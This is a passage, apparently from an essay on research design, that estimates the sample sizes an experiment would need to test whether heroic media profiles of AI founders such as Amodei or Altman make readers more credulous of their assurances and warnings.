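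The researchers would have to choose between a real founder and an invented one. People already have opinions of Musk, and one article is unlikely to change them much. An invented founder would avoid this problem, but Hammond and her colleagues used an unknown leader when they found almost no effect of crediting a company's success to leadership. A real founder whom most people don't know would be a good compromise, and Amodei seems to qualify, judging by how many people have no opinion of Anthropic. Every sentence in his three profiles would have to be true, and the profiles would differ only in which facts they included and emphasized.

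The main practical difficulty is size. Suppose heroic coverage increases belief by 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on the 0-to-100 scale typically varied by 25 points, that would be a difference of 5 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. The number of people needed in each of two groups is then

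*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. With *d* = 0.2 this comes to about 400.

The real difference may be smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. In the larger experiments by Hammond and colleagues, crediting leadership explained at most about 1% of the variation in people's opinions, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

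Testing whether heroic coverage affects assurances and warnings differently requires even more participants. Researchers must compare responses to the assurance between readers of heroic and neutral coverage, do the same for the warning, and then compare the two differences. Random error in all four averages adds to the uncertainty of the result.

| Question | Difference to detect | People per group | Total |
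|---|---|---|---|
| Does a heroic profile increase belief in an assurance? | 0.2 | about 400 | about 800 |
| The same, if the effect is smaller | 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 3,140 |
| Does the effect differ between assurances and warnings? | 0.2 | about 785 | about 3,140 |
| The same, if the effects are closer together | 0.1 | about 3,140 | about 12,560 |

These totals leave out the critical profile, which would raise the third to about 4,700. A typical national poll of 1,000 to 2,000 people is large enough to answer only the first question. If heroic coverage increased belief in assurances by 0.2 and in warnings by 0.1, a study of 3,000 people would probably be too small to detect the 0.1 difference. If a smaller study reports that founders' warnings work and their assurances don't, one result may have reached statistical significance and the other fallen just short by chance.

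If an experiment with 785 people in each group found no difference between heroic and neutral profiles, researchers could rule out an effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations, but only for one article read once. Readers have seen hundreds of articles about founders like Altman, and the combined effect could be larger. Those articles could also have shaped readers' trust before the experiment began, in which case one more profile would change little, even if the coverage as a whole had changed their trust a great deal.
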